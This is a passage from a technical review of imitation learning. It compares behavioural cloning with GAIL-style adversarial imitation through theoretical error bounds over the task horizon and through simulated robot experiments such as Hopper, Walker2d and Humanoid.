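The extra factor appears because one wrong action can put the learner in the wrong state for the rest of the task, which can count for as much as 1/(1 − γ) steps after discounting. In the corridor, a 1% action error limits the occupancy mismatch to at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. Learner B's mismatch is 0.50, half of that limit, and Learner A's is 0.02.

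Xu and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, cloning's loss must grow with the square of the horizon. Their example has a single decision between two permanent states, one worth +1 per step and the other −1. The expert picks the good state 90% of the time and the clone 85%. At γ = 0.99 the clone loses 9.9 points, while the theorem's bound is about 295. The loss in this example is proportional to ε/(1 − γ)², whereas the theorem has √ε. Because ε shrinks as the horizon grows (the one decision takes up a smaller share of the expert's time), the clone's actual loss grows only linearly. The example therefore supports the formula less strongly than the word "tight" suggests.

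*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also gives a linear bound. A moment here is the average of some function over a policy's states and actions, such as the robot's speed or its distance from the wall. Suppose the discriminator can represent the true reward, and the learner matches the expert's average to within ε per step for every function the discriminator can represent. Then the learner's total reward over H steps is at most εH below the expert's.

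Both linear results assume unlimited expert data in their basic form, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, point out. The 2020 paper does include a version for finite data:

V_E − V ≤ (‖r‖_D / (1 − γ)) × (policy error + sampling error + optimisation error).

The policy error is the smallest mismatch that any policy available to the learner can achieve. The sampling error falls with more recorded data and rises with the flexibility of the discriminator. The optimisation error is the mismatch that training fails to remove. The factor ‖r‖_D is large when the true reward is hard to express as a combination of the discriminator's functions.

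The discriminator therefore has to be flexible enough to detect a bad policy, but not so flexible that it fits accidents of the sample. One that could only output constants would find no mismatch in even a terrible policy. In simulated locomotion tests, Xu and colleagues penalised steep gradients in the discriminator, and penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 worked better than 0 or 10. Their theorem takes the optimisation error as given, so it does not guarantee that training will make it small.

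Another experiment varied γ on three simulated locomotion tasks with three demonstrations each. Cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew, which is consistent with the bounds. With many demonstrations, cloning's action error became so small that the horizon factor no longer dominated, and cloning performed competitively.

### The H² barrier

A bound in terms of ε does not give the number of demonstrations needed to make ε small. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) state their results in terms of the number of demonstrations, N. Their tasks have S possible states, last exactly H steps and give at most one point per step. The table shows their results, without constant factors, for demonstrations from a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

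| What the learner has | Loss that some method achieves | Loss that no method can beat on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| N episodes in which it may question the expert | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| Recordings and the exact transition probabilities | the smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^(3/2)/N | SH/N |

Cloning achieves the loss in the first row, so no other method that uses only recordings can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The second row is more surprising, because it means that the H² remains even when a method can query the expert, as DAgger does.

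Ross and Bagnell's earlier example of quadratic growth concerned a learner with a fixed error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that a clone trained on a single demonstration solves that example perfectly, so they needed a task that would be hard for every learner. In their construction, the expert's action moves the learner to a new state at random, and any other action can send it to a bad state permanently. Most states are rare, with a probability of 1/(N + 1) each at any step. The expert's choice in a given state may also change from one step to the next, so seeing what it does there at step 3 doesn't help the learner at step 4.

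After N demonstrations, about 37% of the rare states remain unseen at any given step. The learner's chance of reaching one of these unseen states is roughly proportional to S/N, and it must then act without a demonstration to copy. If it chooses the wrong action, it fails for the rest of the task. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which this can happen, and the other from the number of steps lost when it does.

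GAIL practises but never queries the expert, so it does not exactly match any row of the table. The proof of the H² barrier relies on the learner not knowing where actions lead from unseen states, which it would learn with enough practice. With an accurate simulator, GAIL is therefore closest to the bottom row. Rajaraman and colleagues cite robotics simulators as a reason to study known transitions.

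With 20 states and 10,000 demonstrations, the formulas without constants give a loss of 20 points for cloning at H = 100 and 2 points for MIMIC-MD, the method in the bottom row, which uses known transitions. At H = 400, the losses are 320 and 16. MIMIC-MD copies the expert exactly wherever the demonstrations show the expert's action, and matches distributions only in the remaining states. GAIL matches distributions everywhere, so MIMIC-MD's guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

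### Why one demonstration can suffice

Xu and colleagues (2022) give a general bound of order H√(S/N) on the loss of a method that matches occupancy everywhere. The bound grows linearly with the task length H, but when there are fewer demonstrations (N) than states (S), it exceeds H, the largest possible loss. It therefore cannot explain why adversarial methods often match an expert after a single demonstration.

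The 2022 paper studies TV-AIL, a method related to GAIL that measures the occupancy mismatch at each step by total variation instead of Jensen-Shannon divergence. One test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run effectively ends when it falls. Another used an artificial task with 19 good states and one bad state. The table gives the reward lost relative to the expert after one demonstration, averaged over five runs on Hopper and 20 on the artificial task. A negative loss means the learner outscored the expert.

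| Task and method | H = 100 | H = 500 | H = 1,000 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, cloning | 2.6 | 571 | 2,543 | 6,241 |
| Hopper, TV-AIL | 15.9 | −5.5 | 33.2 | −31.8 |
| Artificial task, cloning | 98.9 | 498.9 | 998.9 | 1,998.9 |
| Artificial task, TV-AIL | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Behavioral cloning did at least as well as TV-AIL on Hopper at 100 steps, but its loss then grew much faster than the task length. TV-AIL's loss had no upward trend on Hopper and stayed almost constant on the artificial task.

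The paper's theorem covers tasks structured like the artificial one. From any good state, the expert's action can lead to any other good state, while a wrong action leads to a bad state that the learner can never leave. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and finds the best match, its expected loss is of order min(1, √(S/N)), which does not depend on H. The hard task behind the H² barrier belongs to this family, so knowing the transition probabilities makes it easy for TV-AIL, although it is hard for every method that lacks them.

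In a two-step example, the learner starts in good state 1 or good state 2 with equal probability. Two demonstrations both start in state 1. One stays there for the second step, and the other moves to state 2. Neither shows what to do in state 2 at the first step.

A clone has no data for that situation and, in this model, picks between the two actions at random. It makes a mistake in a quarter of all runs and loses both points each time, so its average loss is 0.5 points per run.

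TV-AIL has the same gap in its data, but it also has to match the states at the second step. Let β be its probability of taking the expert's action in state 2 at the first step. The total mismatch over both steps is 2 − β. The mismatch at the first step doesn't depend on β, but a wrong action leads to the bad state at the second, which no demonstration visits. The total is smallest at β = 1, so TV-AIL recovers the expert's action without having seen it, and its loss is zero.

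The same reasoning applies to longer tasks, working backwards from the end. A wrong action at any step before the last would show up at a later step as a visit to a bad state. The last action has no such check, so the loss can reach one point but no more.

TV-AIL does not need an accurate estimate of the expert's occupancy measure to succeed this way. On the artificial task at H = 1,000, the estimate from one demonstration was off by 1,895 out of a possible 2,000, yet the learner lost only 0.71 points because the bad state was absent from the demonstration.

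The theorem's assumptions are strict for a robot. A real hopping robot can survive many slightly wrong actions, and its designers don't know the exact transition probabilities. Xu and colleagues expect similar results when practice gives an accurate estimate of the learner's occupancy measure. They also extend the theorem to imperfect optimisation, which adds a term of order e/c, where e is the remaining optimisation error and c is the smallest probability that the learner gets from one good state to another after an expert action. If the learner rarely reaches some good states, c is small and the guarantee is weak.

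On other tasks, linear growth in error with task length is unavoidable for TV-AIL. For example, a machine might start in one of two rooms and stay there for the whole task. At each step, it earns a point for pressing the right button of two, neither of which moves it. A wrong press doesn't change the machine's later positions, so matching those positions to the expert's does nothing to correct it.

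Matching can even cause an error here. Suppose each room is equally likely, but by chance four of ten demonstrations start in room 1 and six in room 2. The machine cannot change how often it starts in each room, so it starts in room 1 50% of the time, compared with 40% in the recordings. Pressing the wrong button on a fifth of its visits to room 1 gives exactly the same total mismatch as copying the expert perfectly. TV-AIL may therefore choose the faulty policy, although the recordings show the right button for both rooms and a clone would copy it. For tasks of this kind, Xu and colleagues prove that the loss can be of order H√(S/N), or of order H when demonstrations are scarce. They consider such isolated states rare in practice.

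### Behavioural cloning with linear growth

The other half of the comparison, that cloning's loss must grow with H², also depends on assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the log loss, which adds up −log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs. This is already a common way to train a cloned policy. For a deterministic expert and n demonstrations, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

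V_E − V ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where the values are now undiscounted totals, R is the largest possible reward for the whole task, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If every step is worth up to one point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly. If the robot earns a single point for reaching its dock, the bound does not depend on H at all.

The result requires realizability, meaning that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Otherwise, the horizon can matter again. Linear growth also requires log |Π| to stay roughly constant as the task gets longer, which is reasonable when the same network chooses the action at every step. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H and the bound becomes quadratic. This reconciles the result with the H² barrier, since Rajaraman and colleagues allow a different policy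 at every step. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical work shares parameters across steps.

The proof counts errors by whole trajectories. Let p be the probability that a trajectory contains at least one step where the learner and the expert choose different actions. The two policies produce the same trajectory up to their first disagreement, so p is the same whichever policy chooses the actions. The analysis can therefore move from the learner's states to the expert's without an extra factor of H. The learner loses nothing on a trajectory with no disagreement and at most R on any other, so its expected loss is at most R × p.

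This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for the corridor. With an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, p is 63%, and the limit of 63 lost steps is above the actual loss of 37. The new proof rules out an error rate that stays at 1% per step, spread evenly, as the recordings get longer, because longer demonstrations give a shared policy more chances to reveal such errors during training. The average error per step can stay high if the mistakes are concentrated in a few unusual runs, but then most runs contain no mistake to compound. The older analysis combined the worst case for each situation, which cannot occur together under these assumptions.

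If the expert acts partly at random rather than deterministically, the worst-case loss is of order H√(log |Π| / n), so keeping the loss fixed as the task grows requires a number of demonstrations proportional to H². Foster and colleagues show that this number grows only linearly with H if no single action changes the expert's expected future reward by much. A person operating a robot by joystick is unlikely to give exactly the same command each time the robot reaches the same position, so the analysis of partly random experts may be the relevant one for human demonstrations.

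Foster and colleagues tested the effect of task length on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker with a 17-dimensional state and six joint controls. They trained an expert network by reinforcement learning and made its actions deterministic. They then cloned it with a new network of the same design, which ensured that the clone could represent the expert's policy (realizability). They varied task length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed at about one. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the clone's loss of reward relative to the expert was largely independent of task length. Without the rescaling, this loss would grow linearly with task length.

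This is a good check of the theorem in conditions that suit it. The test did not include GAIL, so it does not compare the methods. It also covers shorter tasks than the Hopper experiment, in which the clone's loss per step rose from 0.03 at 100 steps to 3.1 at 2,000. The two findings are compatible because the Hopper clone had only one demonstration. With n = 1, the bound is larger than R, so any loss is consistent with it.

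Another test used a task that becomes harder as it gets longer. A small language model had to complete a string of brackets, closing each one in the right order, and its clone's loss did increase with H. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy. Loss on a robot's task could also grow with length if the extra time requires new manoeuvres rather than more repetitions of the same one.

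### Whether practice escapes the lower bound

Foster and colleagues also prove that no imitation method can guarantee a loss below order H/n on every task, and they state that this holds "even with online access, recoverability, and known dynamics". The formal theorem applies to learners that practise while an expert labels the states they reach. GAIL practises without an expert, so whether the bound applies to it depends on the proof.

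The proof uses an environment with two states, in which the learner stays for the whole task in whichever state it starts in. One state is rare, with a starting probability of about 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Two possible experts behave identically in the common state but choose different actions in the rare one. There is roughly a 37% chance that no demonstration starts in the rare state, in which case the learner cannot tell which expert to imitate. If a later task does start there, the learner may choose wrongly at all H steps.

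Unlimited practice would not help, because the environment responds the same way whichever expert produced the recordings. The learner could know the transitions perfectly and still have no information about the right action.

This task closely resembles the machine that stays in one room. Actions never affect later states in either case, so there is no distribution shift for practice to correct. The loss grows with H only because the learner repeats the same mistake. The lower bound therefore rules out a method that improves on cloning's linear rate in every task, but large gains remain possible where a wrong action has visible consequences, such as a fall. Foster and colleagues likewise expect inverse reinforcement learning to need fewer demonstrations than cloning in some situations but not in all.

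### What a worst-case bound means for a robot

An upper bound limits the loss on every task that meets its assumptions, so it is usually far higher than the actual loss on any one task. Learner A, for example, lost one point, while the cloning bound was 2,835. A quadratic bound for cloning and a linear one for GAIL therefore do not prove that GAIL will do better on a particular robot. A lower bound proves only that a hard task exists, and the robot's task may be nothing like it.

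The bounds can also be useless for planning how much data to collect. A network like the Walker2d expert, with two layers of 64 units, has about 5,700 weights. At 32 bits per weight, log |Π| is about 126,000, and the bound from Foster and colleagues falls below the total reward only after roughly a million demonstrations. Their reported Walker2d tests used at most hundreds. Finer measures of the network's complexity would reduce the figure, but this simple count shows how far a correct bound can be from performance in practice. The bounds that contain S are no easier to apply, because a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states.

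The theorems can help a team decide what to check: whether the robot can recover from a wrong action, whether the demonstrations include its unusual starting positions, and whether a bad action leads to states the expert never visits. If a bad action does lead to such states, practice gives an adversarial learner information that the demonstrations lack. If its only effect is a lower reward at that moment, another demonstration in the right state is likely to help more than any amount of practice.

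## Theorems on continuous actions, limited policies and practice in the environment

Foster and colleagues' linear bound for cloning counts the trajectories on which the learner and the expert choose different actions. When there are only a few possible actions, a good clone can match the expert exactly on most trajectories. A steering angle is a real number, however, so a clone that steers 12.31 degrees where the nurse steers 12.30 counts as disagreeing with her. In a simple case from Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a learner given n exact examples of a one-dimensional policy can reduce its average error to about 1/n, yet in the worst case it almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly. The probability of a disagreement is then 1, so the bound does not rule out even the worst possible performance.

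To be useful for robots, a theorem has to account for the size of action errors and how they change over time. Simchowitz and colleagues show that these errors can grow exponentially.

### Exponential growth on a stable machine

In their setting, the learner receives n recordings of a deterministic expert, each H steps long. It cannot practise in the environment or query the expert, and it is not given the function f that maps the state x_t and action u_t to the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).

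Exponential growth would be no surprise on a machine that topples at the slightest touch, so the main theorem assumes a very stable one. Take two runs that start in states x₁ and x₁′ and use actions u and u′. The machine is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σ C ρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖, summed over k = 1, …, t.

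The effect of any disturbance must fade at this rate. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, about a third of the effect remains after ten steps. The condition must hold both when the machine follows a fixed list of commands and when the expert is correcting it.

The theorem covers what the paper calls simple policies. A simple policy depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. Examples include smooth deterministic networks and networks that add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to a smooth output.

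Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which a learner can reduce its action error on the expert's states to about ε_n, a number that shrinks as recordings accumulate. But for any algorithm that returns a simple policy, at least one task in the family produces a loss in use of at least

constant × min(1.05^H × ε_n, 1/(ML²)).

L limits how steeply the policy's average action can change, and M limits how sharply it can bend. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The loss stops growing at the cap, which is lower for policies that can bend more sharply. The bound applies equally to cloning, reinforcement learning from stored data, and inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment.

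### Two machines that look the same in the recordings

The proof uses two machines that require opposite corrections. Each has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and the action adds directly to both. For one choice of the paper's parameter, x evolves as follows:

Machine 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u_x

Machine 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u_x

Both machines are stable when left alone. Machine 1 is stable because its coordinates are linked. A positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back.

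In this part of the task, x is always 0 in the expert's recordings. The expert cancels the effect of y with u_x = −0.75y on both machines, so a learner that copies the expert does this too. The cancellation removes the link that kept Machine 1 stable. The learner must also respond to x itself, but the recordings don't show how.

Suppose it uses u_x = ax − 0.75y. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a on Machine 1 and by a − 0.875 on Machine 2. For x to shrink, a must be between −2.5 and −0.5 on Machine 1 but between −0.125 and 1.875 on Machine 2, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, a = −0.31, x still grows by about 19% per step on either machine, or thirtyfold in 20 steps. The expert avoids this problem because it has access to the machine's identity.

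Because a learner could copy these linear responses perfectly, the full construction adds a region where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only estimate. The estimation error pushes x away from zero. A learner could keep both machines stable by sending no commands, but it would then fail to reproduce the recorded actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated version of this task. As training continued, the clone's error on held-out recordings fell while its error when controlling the machine rose. Random commands eventually did better than any learned policy, because the machine's stability limited the errors they caused.

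This system was designed to be difficult, and continuous actions do not always make error grow exponentially. Foster and colleagues' Walker2d clones also used continuous actions to control the joints, but their loss depended little on task length. The theorem proves that good performance on recorded demonstrations cannot rule out exponential growth in error, even on a stable system.

The result is stronger when the uncontrolled machine need not be stable. The growth factor becomes 2^H, up to a constant cap, and the bound applies to every policy learned only from recordings, including policies with memory. The proof requires the state dimension to grow at least in proportion to log H. This version may better describe a standing legged robot, which falls over without active control.

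### How broader data and other policies escape the bound

The two machines are indistinguishable because x is always exactly zero in the recordings. If someone nudged the machine during the demonstrations, the recordings would show how the expert responds to other values of x.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's data is spread out enough, with a loss that grows linearly in H for a given action error. At every step after the first, the expert's states must have a probability density that varies gradually over a convex region, with little probability near the edge. The expert must also correct deviations, the expert's and clone's policies must both be smooth, and the clone's error must already be small. Adding random noise to the expert's actions can spread the data enough if those actions can push the system in every direction.

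Other kinds of policy can avoid the main bound without better data. Suppose the state x changes to ±1.5x + u after command u, and the learner does not know the sign. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the result of one command. A different policy can alternate between u = 1.5x and u = −1.5x. One of these commands cancels the ±1.5x term exactly, so the state reaches zero within two steps.

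A policy can also choose between the two corrections at random, with a 50% chance at each step of setting x to zero and a 50% chance of tripling it. Large errors still occur, but they become rare. This is why the paper's bound is weaker for random policies in general than for simple ones.

These examples suggest a new explanation for two popular designs in robot learning. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, so its randomness can depend on the state. Action chunking carries out several planned actions before using a new observation, which gives a stable machine time to damp the error. In the simulated task, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. The explanation for chunking assumes that the machine is stable on its own, so it would not apply to a robot that falls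 without constant feedback.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the lower bound as evidence that changing the learning procedure cannot prevent exponential growth in error, so it changes how actions are executed and how data are collected instead. That reading is right for learners that have only recordings, but GAIL can also practise on the machine, and a single trial with x away from zero would reveal which machine it was controlling. A learner that knew the dynamics could in principle prevent the exponential growth by considering only policies that keep the machine stable. Simchowitz and colleagues leave the benefits and limits of practice as an open question, so their theorem gives a reason to practise but no guarantee for GAIL.

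### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Misspecification means the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) lists several common causes. A self-driving car may not recognise a hand gesture that a human driver would obey. A humanoid robot has different proportions from the person it imitates. Even two robots of the same model can differ through wear or small manufacturing faults. More demonstrations cannot remove the resulting error, because no policy available to the learner reproduces the expert everywhere.

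Such a learner can't avoid every mistake, and it needs practice to find out which ones do the most harm. Suppose the corridor robot's network can represent only Learner A and Learner B. Cloning cannot tell them apart, but a few hundred practice steps would probably show that B gets stuck against the wall.

Practice can still take an impractical number of trials. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use an existing lower bound in which the learner chooses among C policies, none of which is the expert's. C can be as large as 2^H for a task of H steps, which is over a million when H is 20. To find a nearly optimal policy, any algorithm needs a number of expert queries or environment trials proportional to C. The bound holds even if the expert reveals the long-term value of each action and the learner sees the true reward.

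The main constraints here are computation and trials, not demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a tournament algorithm for which the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log C. But it requires known dynamics and compares every pair of policies, which is infeasible for neural networks.

To make the search manageable, the GUITAR algorithm starts practice episodes from states in the recordings instead of always at the beginning. A robot learning a backflip, for example, could begin some episodes halfway through the flip. GUITAR works backwards from the last step and improves the policy at each of these starting states.

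This works if the learner's limited policies can still make most of the available improvements, a condition the paper calls reward-agnostic policy completeness. For a current policy π and a reward r, let A(s, a) be the advantage of taking action a in state s. The completeness error is

ε_Π = maximum over π and r of { E[ max over all actions a of A(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of E[ A(s, π′(s)) ] },

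where E averages over the expert's states. The first term is the improvement available to someone who could choose the best action separately in every state. The second is the improvement available to the learner, whose policy must come from its class Π. The outer maximum makes the condition hold for every reward that training might produce.

Suppose, for example, that a robot cannot distinguish two equally common states. In the first, turning left would gain 0.4 points over its current action and turning right would gain nothing. In the second, turning right would gain 0.2 points and turning left would gain nothing. Choosing the best action in each state would gain 0.3 points on average, but the robot has to do the same thing in both, so its best choice is to turn left, which gains 0.2 on average. The difference for this policy and reward is 0.1.

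With unlimited demonstrations and at most one point per step, GUITAR's loss satisfies

V_E − V ≤ H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(ln |R| / n),

where ε is the error of each policy search, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of training rounds. The misspecification term grows linearly with H if ε_Π stays constant. That is a demanding condition, because ε_Π can be as large as H. The learner cannot lose more than H points in total, so the bound is informative only when ε_Π is below 1 and ε is below 1/H. If the difference of 0.1 above were the largest one, the misspecification term would allow a loss of 10 points in a 100-step task.

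Practice that starts from the expert's states can be wasted if the learner cannot reach those states by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend adding starting states from a policy the learner could carry out, even if that policy is worse than the expert's.

Experiments tested this on a simulated four-legged ant in a maze. In one version, a barrier blocked the expert's route, so the ant had to find another. The interactive methods that started the ant from the beginning or from the expert's states failed, while GUITAR succeeded by starting it from states on a feasible route. In another version, the ant ran out of time before it could reach the second half of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than the method that started from the expert's states. A further experiment changed the learner's limb lengths and joint ranges, so the expert's states no longer fitted its body. Starting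 from states that did fit also sped up learning.

GUITAR had a considerable advantage in these tests because its extra states came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which is the policy training is supposed to find. The method also needs a way to start the robot in chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but may be impractical on hardware. Ordinary GAIL uses neither the extra states nor the chosen starts. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not measure whether a learner can recover from a mistake. On a task like walking beside a cliff, recovery may be impossible whatever the policy.

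### The price of practice

In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) calculate how many demonstrations (N) and practice episodes (K) are enough for a given accuracy. Their method, MB-AIL, learns a model of the environment as well as a reward. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy for one episode and record what happens.
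2. Update the reward to favour the expert's behaviour over the learner's.
3. Keep every model of the environment that explains the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one.
4. Choose the policy and model that together promise the highest reward.

The optimistic choice in the last step produces useful exploration. If the predicted reward does not appear, the new data rule out the model that predicted it.

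Suppose the total reward in an episode is at most 1 and the learner may lose at most ε of it. Without constants, logarithms of K, N and H, and smaller terms, sufficient numbers are

N ≈ σ_E² log |R| / ε²

K ≈ [1 + σ² (d log |P| + log |R|)] / ε².

Here σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any candidate reward, and σ² is the largest variance for any policy the method considers. |R| and |P| are the numbers of candidate rewards and environment models. The eluder dimension, d, measures how many times a model can fit all past observations and still be wrong about the next one. Halving the permitted loss requires four times as many demonstrations and practice episodes. The number of episodes hardly depends on their length, although longer episodes contain more steps.

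Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds that apply to every imitation method on their hardest tasks:

N ≥ constant × σ_E² / ε²

K ≥ constant × σ² (log |P|)² e^(−N) / ε².

The bound on demonstrations matches MB-AIL's requirement except for the factor log |R|. The bound on practice is harder to interpret because it contains e^(−N), which falls from 0.37 with one demonstration to 0.00005 with ten. This bound quickly becomes trivial as demonstrations are added, and Li and colleagues claim near-optimal use of practice only when demonstrations are scarce.

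Practice doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. The table compares MB-AIL's requirement with Foster and colleagues' requirement for cloning. In the table, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and σ² is the relevant variance.

| Expert | Environment | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log \|Π\| / ε | log \|R\| / ε |
| Deterministic | Random | log \|Π\| / ε | σ² log \|R\| / ε² |
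| Random | Either | σ² log \|Π\| / ε² | σ² log \|R\| / ε² |

Adversarial imitation has the advantage when rewards are much simpler than policies. With only one candidate reward, adversarial imitation needs no demonstrations. Cloning has the advantage when a simple, deterministic expert acts in a very random environment. Cloning only has to copy the expert's actions, while an adversarial learner must also estimate where the expert tends to go from recordings that vary by chance.

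A neural-network version of MB-AIL learned three simulated tasks from 64 demonstrations each. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

OPT-AIL, a recent adversarial method that does not learn a model of the environment, needed about 210,000 to 320,000 steps to reach its best performance, compared with 60,000 to 120,000 for MB-AIL. At the corridor robot's ten commands per second, 60,000 steps would take 100 minutes. Ho and Ermon's usual 25 million steps for GAIL would take 29 days, although their experiments had different stopping points.

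The effect of network size also fits the theoretical idea that rewards can be simpler than policies, though the evidence comes from only one task, Walker2d. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, whereas cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 reduced the score from 4,170 to 705.

### A faster rate for a different objective

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a faster rate for Dually Regularized AIL. The method's error is of order 1/K + 1/N, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the task and on the reward and value functions considered. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much, even if the expert acts partly at random.

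This rate applies to a regularised objective, not to the ordinary difference in performance between expert and learner. The method adds two penalties. One has weight τ and discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, as measured by KL divergence. The other discourages large rewards:

(α/2) × (ω E_E[r²] + (1 − ω) E_π[r²]), added up over the steps,

where α is the weight of the penalty and ω, between 0 and 1, divides it between the expert's states and actions and the learner's. The penalties give the objective more curvature, so random errors in the data move its solution less.

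The theorem bounds how far training is from a saddle point of this penalised problem. Even at the exact saddle point, the policy may earn less reward than the expert, because the penalties change the best solution. For the same reason, the result does not conflict with the 1/ε² lower bounds for ordinary imitation. Zhou and colleagues state that their rate does not apply directly to the unregularised objective.

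Weaker penalties would bring the problem closer to ordinary imitation, but they also make the bound worse. One term in the required number of practice episodes is proportional to H⁵/(τε). If the penalty strength τ has to shrink in proportion to ε, that term grows as 1/ε² again. Doubling the task length H multiplies the term by 32 if the other factors stay the same.

GAIL's entropy term is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Ho and Ermon mostly left this term out, which corresponds to τ = 0, where the new bound is infinite.

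### Asking the expert along the learner's path

A learner that cannot represent the expert's policy may still be able to represent its value function. This function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the expert. Suppose the nurse passes each pillar in the corridor on the left or the right out of habit, and both sides are equally good. To clone her policy, the learner has to represent her choice at every pillar, but to represent the value function, it only has to assign both sides the same value.

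Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show how to use this simpler function. Their algorithm, OVI, learns a policy one time step at a time. It runs the part of the policy it has already learned and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Then it repeatedly finds the value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, and gives more probability to actions with a high value. If the set of candidate value functions contains the expert's, the number of expert queries needed for a loss of at most ε is of order

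H⁵ Q_max⁴ log(A) log |Q| / ε⁴,

apart from some logarithmic factors. Q_max is the largest possible total reward, A is the number of actions and |Q| is the number of candidate value functions. The size of the policy class does not appear. The fourth power of ε is expensive, and a variant reduces it to ε² for expert queries, though not for practice.

This result requires querying the expert. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, in which any learner limited to recordings needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. A learner that chooses actions from a value function may pass a pillar on the side the nurse never used, where it has no recording to follow, but OVI can query the nurse for what to do there.

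Their experiments used four small simulated tasks and expert networks with two layers of 64 units each. Cloning and DAgger, which also queries the expert, did well when the learner's network was the same size as the expert's. Both got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI still performed well with only two units per layer.

GAIL never queries the expert, so OVI's guarantee does not apply to it. Viano and colleagues also assume a finite set of actions, so a robot's continuous commands would first have to be discretised.

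Another of their results, closer to GAIL's situation, is that even a learner that knows the true reward function, can practise in the environment and can query the expert can need a number of episodes proportional to the number of states. The learner knows which states are good but still has to discover which actions lead to them. A discriminator that can represent the true reward therefore doesn't guarantee efficient learning without further assumptions about the environment.

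### Assumptions that neural-network training leaves unmet

GUITAR, MB-AIL and Dually Regularized AIL all train a policy against a learned reward, as GAIL does, but their proofs need conditions that GAIL's alternating gradient steps do not guarantee.

| Assumption in the proofs | GAIL with neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reward updates do almost as well, on average, as the best fixed reward chosen in hindsight | Gradient steps on a discriminator whose objective is not convex in its weights |
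| Each round solves the policy problem, exactly or to a stated accuracy | One small policy update, based on noisy estimates |
| MB-AIL and Dually Regularized AIL explore by being optimistic about uncertain outcomes | Random variation in the policy's actions |
| The candidate functions contain the relevant rewards, models or values | No practical way to check this on a real robot |
| The guarantee applies to an average over the policies from all rounds | Users normally keep a single policy, often the last |

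Each proof makes a different assumption about the candidate functions. GUITAR requires the true reward to be among the candidates but allows the expert's policy to be missing from them. MB-AIL also requires the candidates to include the true environment model and the optimal policy. Dually Regularized AIL requires Bellman completeness, meaning its value functions can represent the result of every planning step, for every reward and every later value estimate that training might produce.

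Averaging over rounds matters because the reward keeps changing in response to the policy. The corridor robot might drive on the left in one round, overcorrect to the right when the discriminator changes, and then return to the left. The average of those policies could match a nurse who divides her time between the two sides, even though no single policy does. A theorem about the average would hold, but a team that kept only the last policy would have a robot that always drives on one side.

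## Simulated comparisons with behavioural cloning and tests of training stability

The theorems mostly assume that training finds a good match between learner and expert. Only experiments can show whether GAIL's alternating network updates find one. Ho and Ermon ran the first such experiments in 2016, on nine simulated tasks. Three were small textbook problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. In a fourth, Reacher, a jointed arm has to reach a target. In the other five (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid), a simulated body has to run. Humanoid is the largest task, with 17 controls and a state described by 376 numbers.

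### The original results

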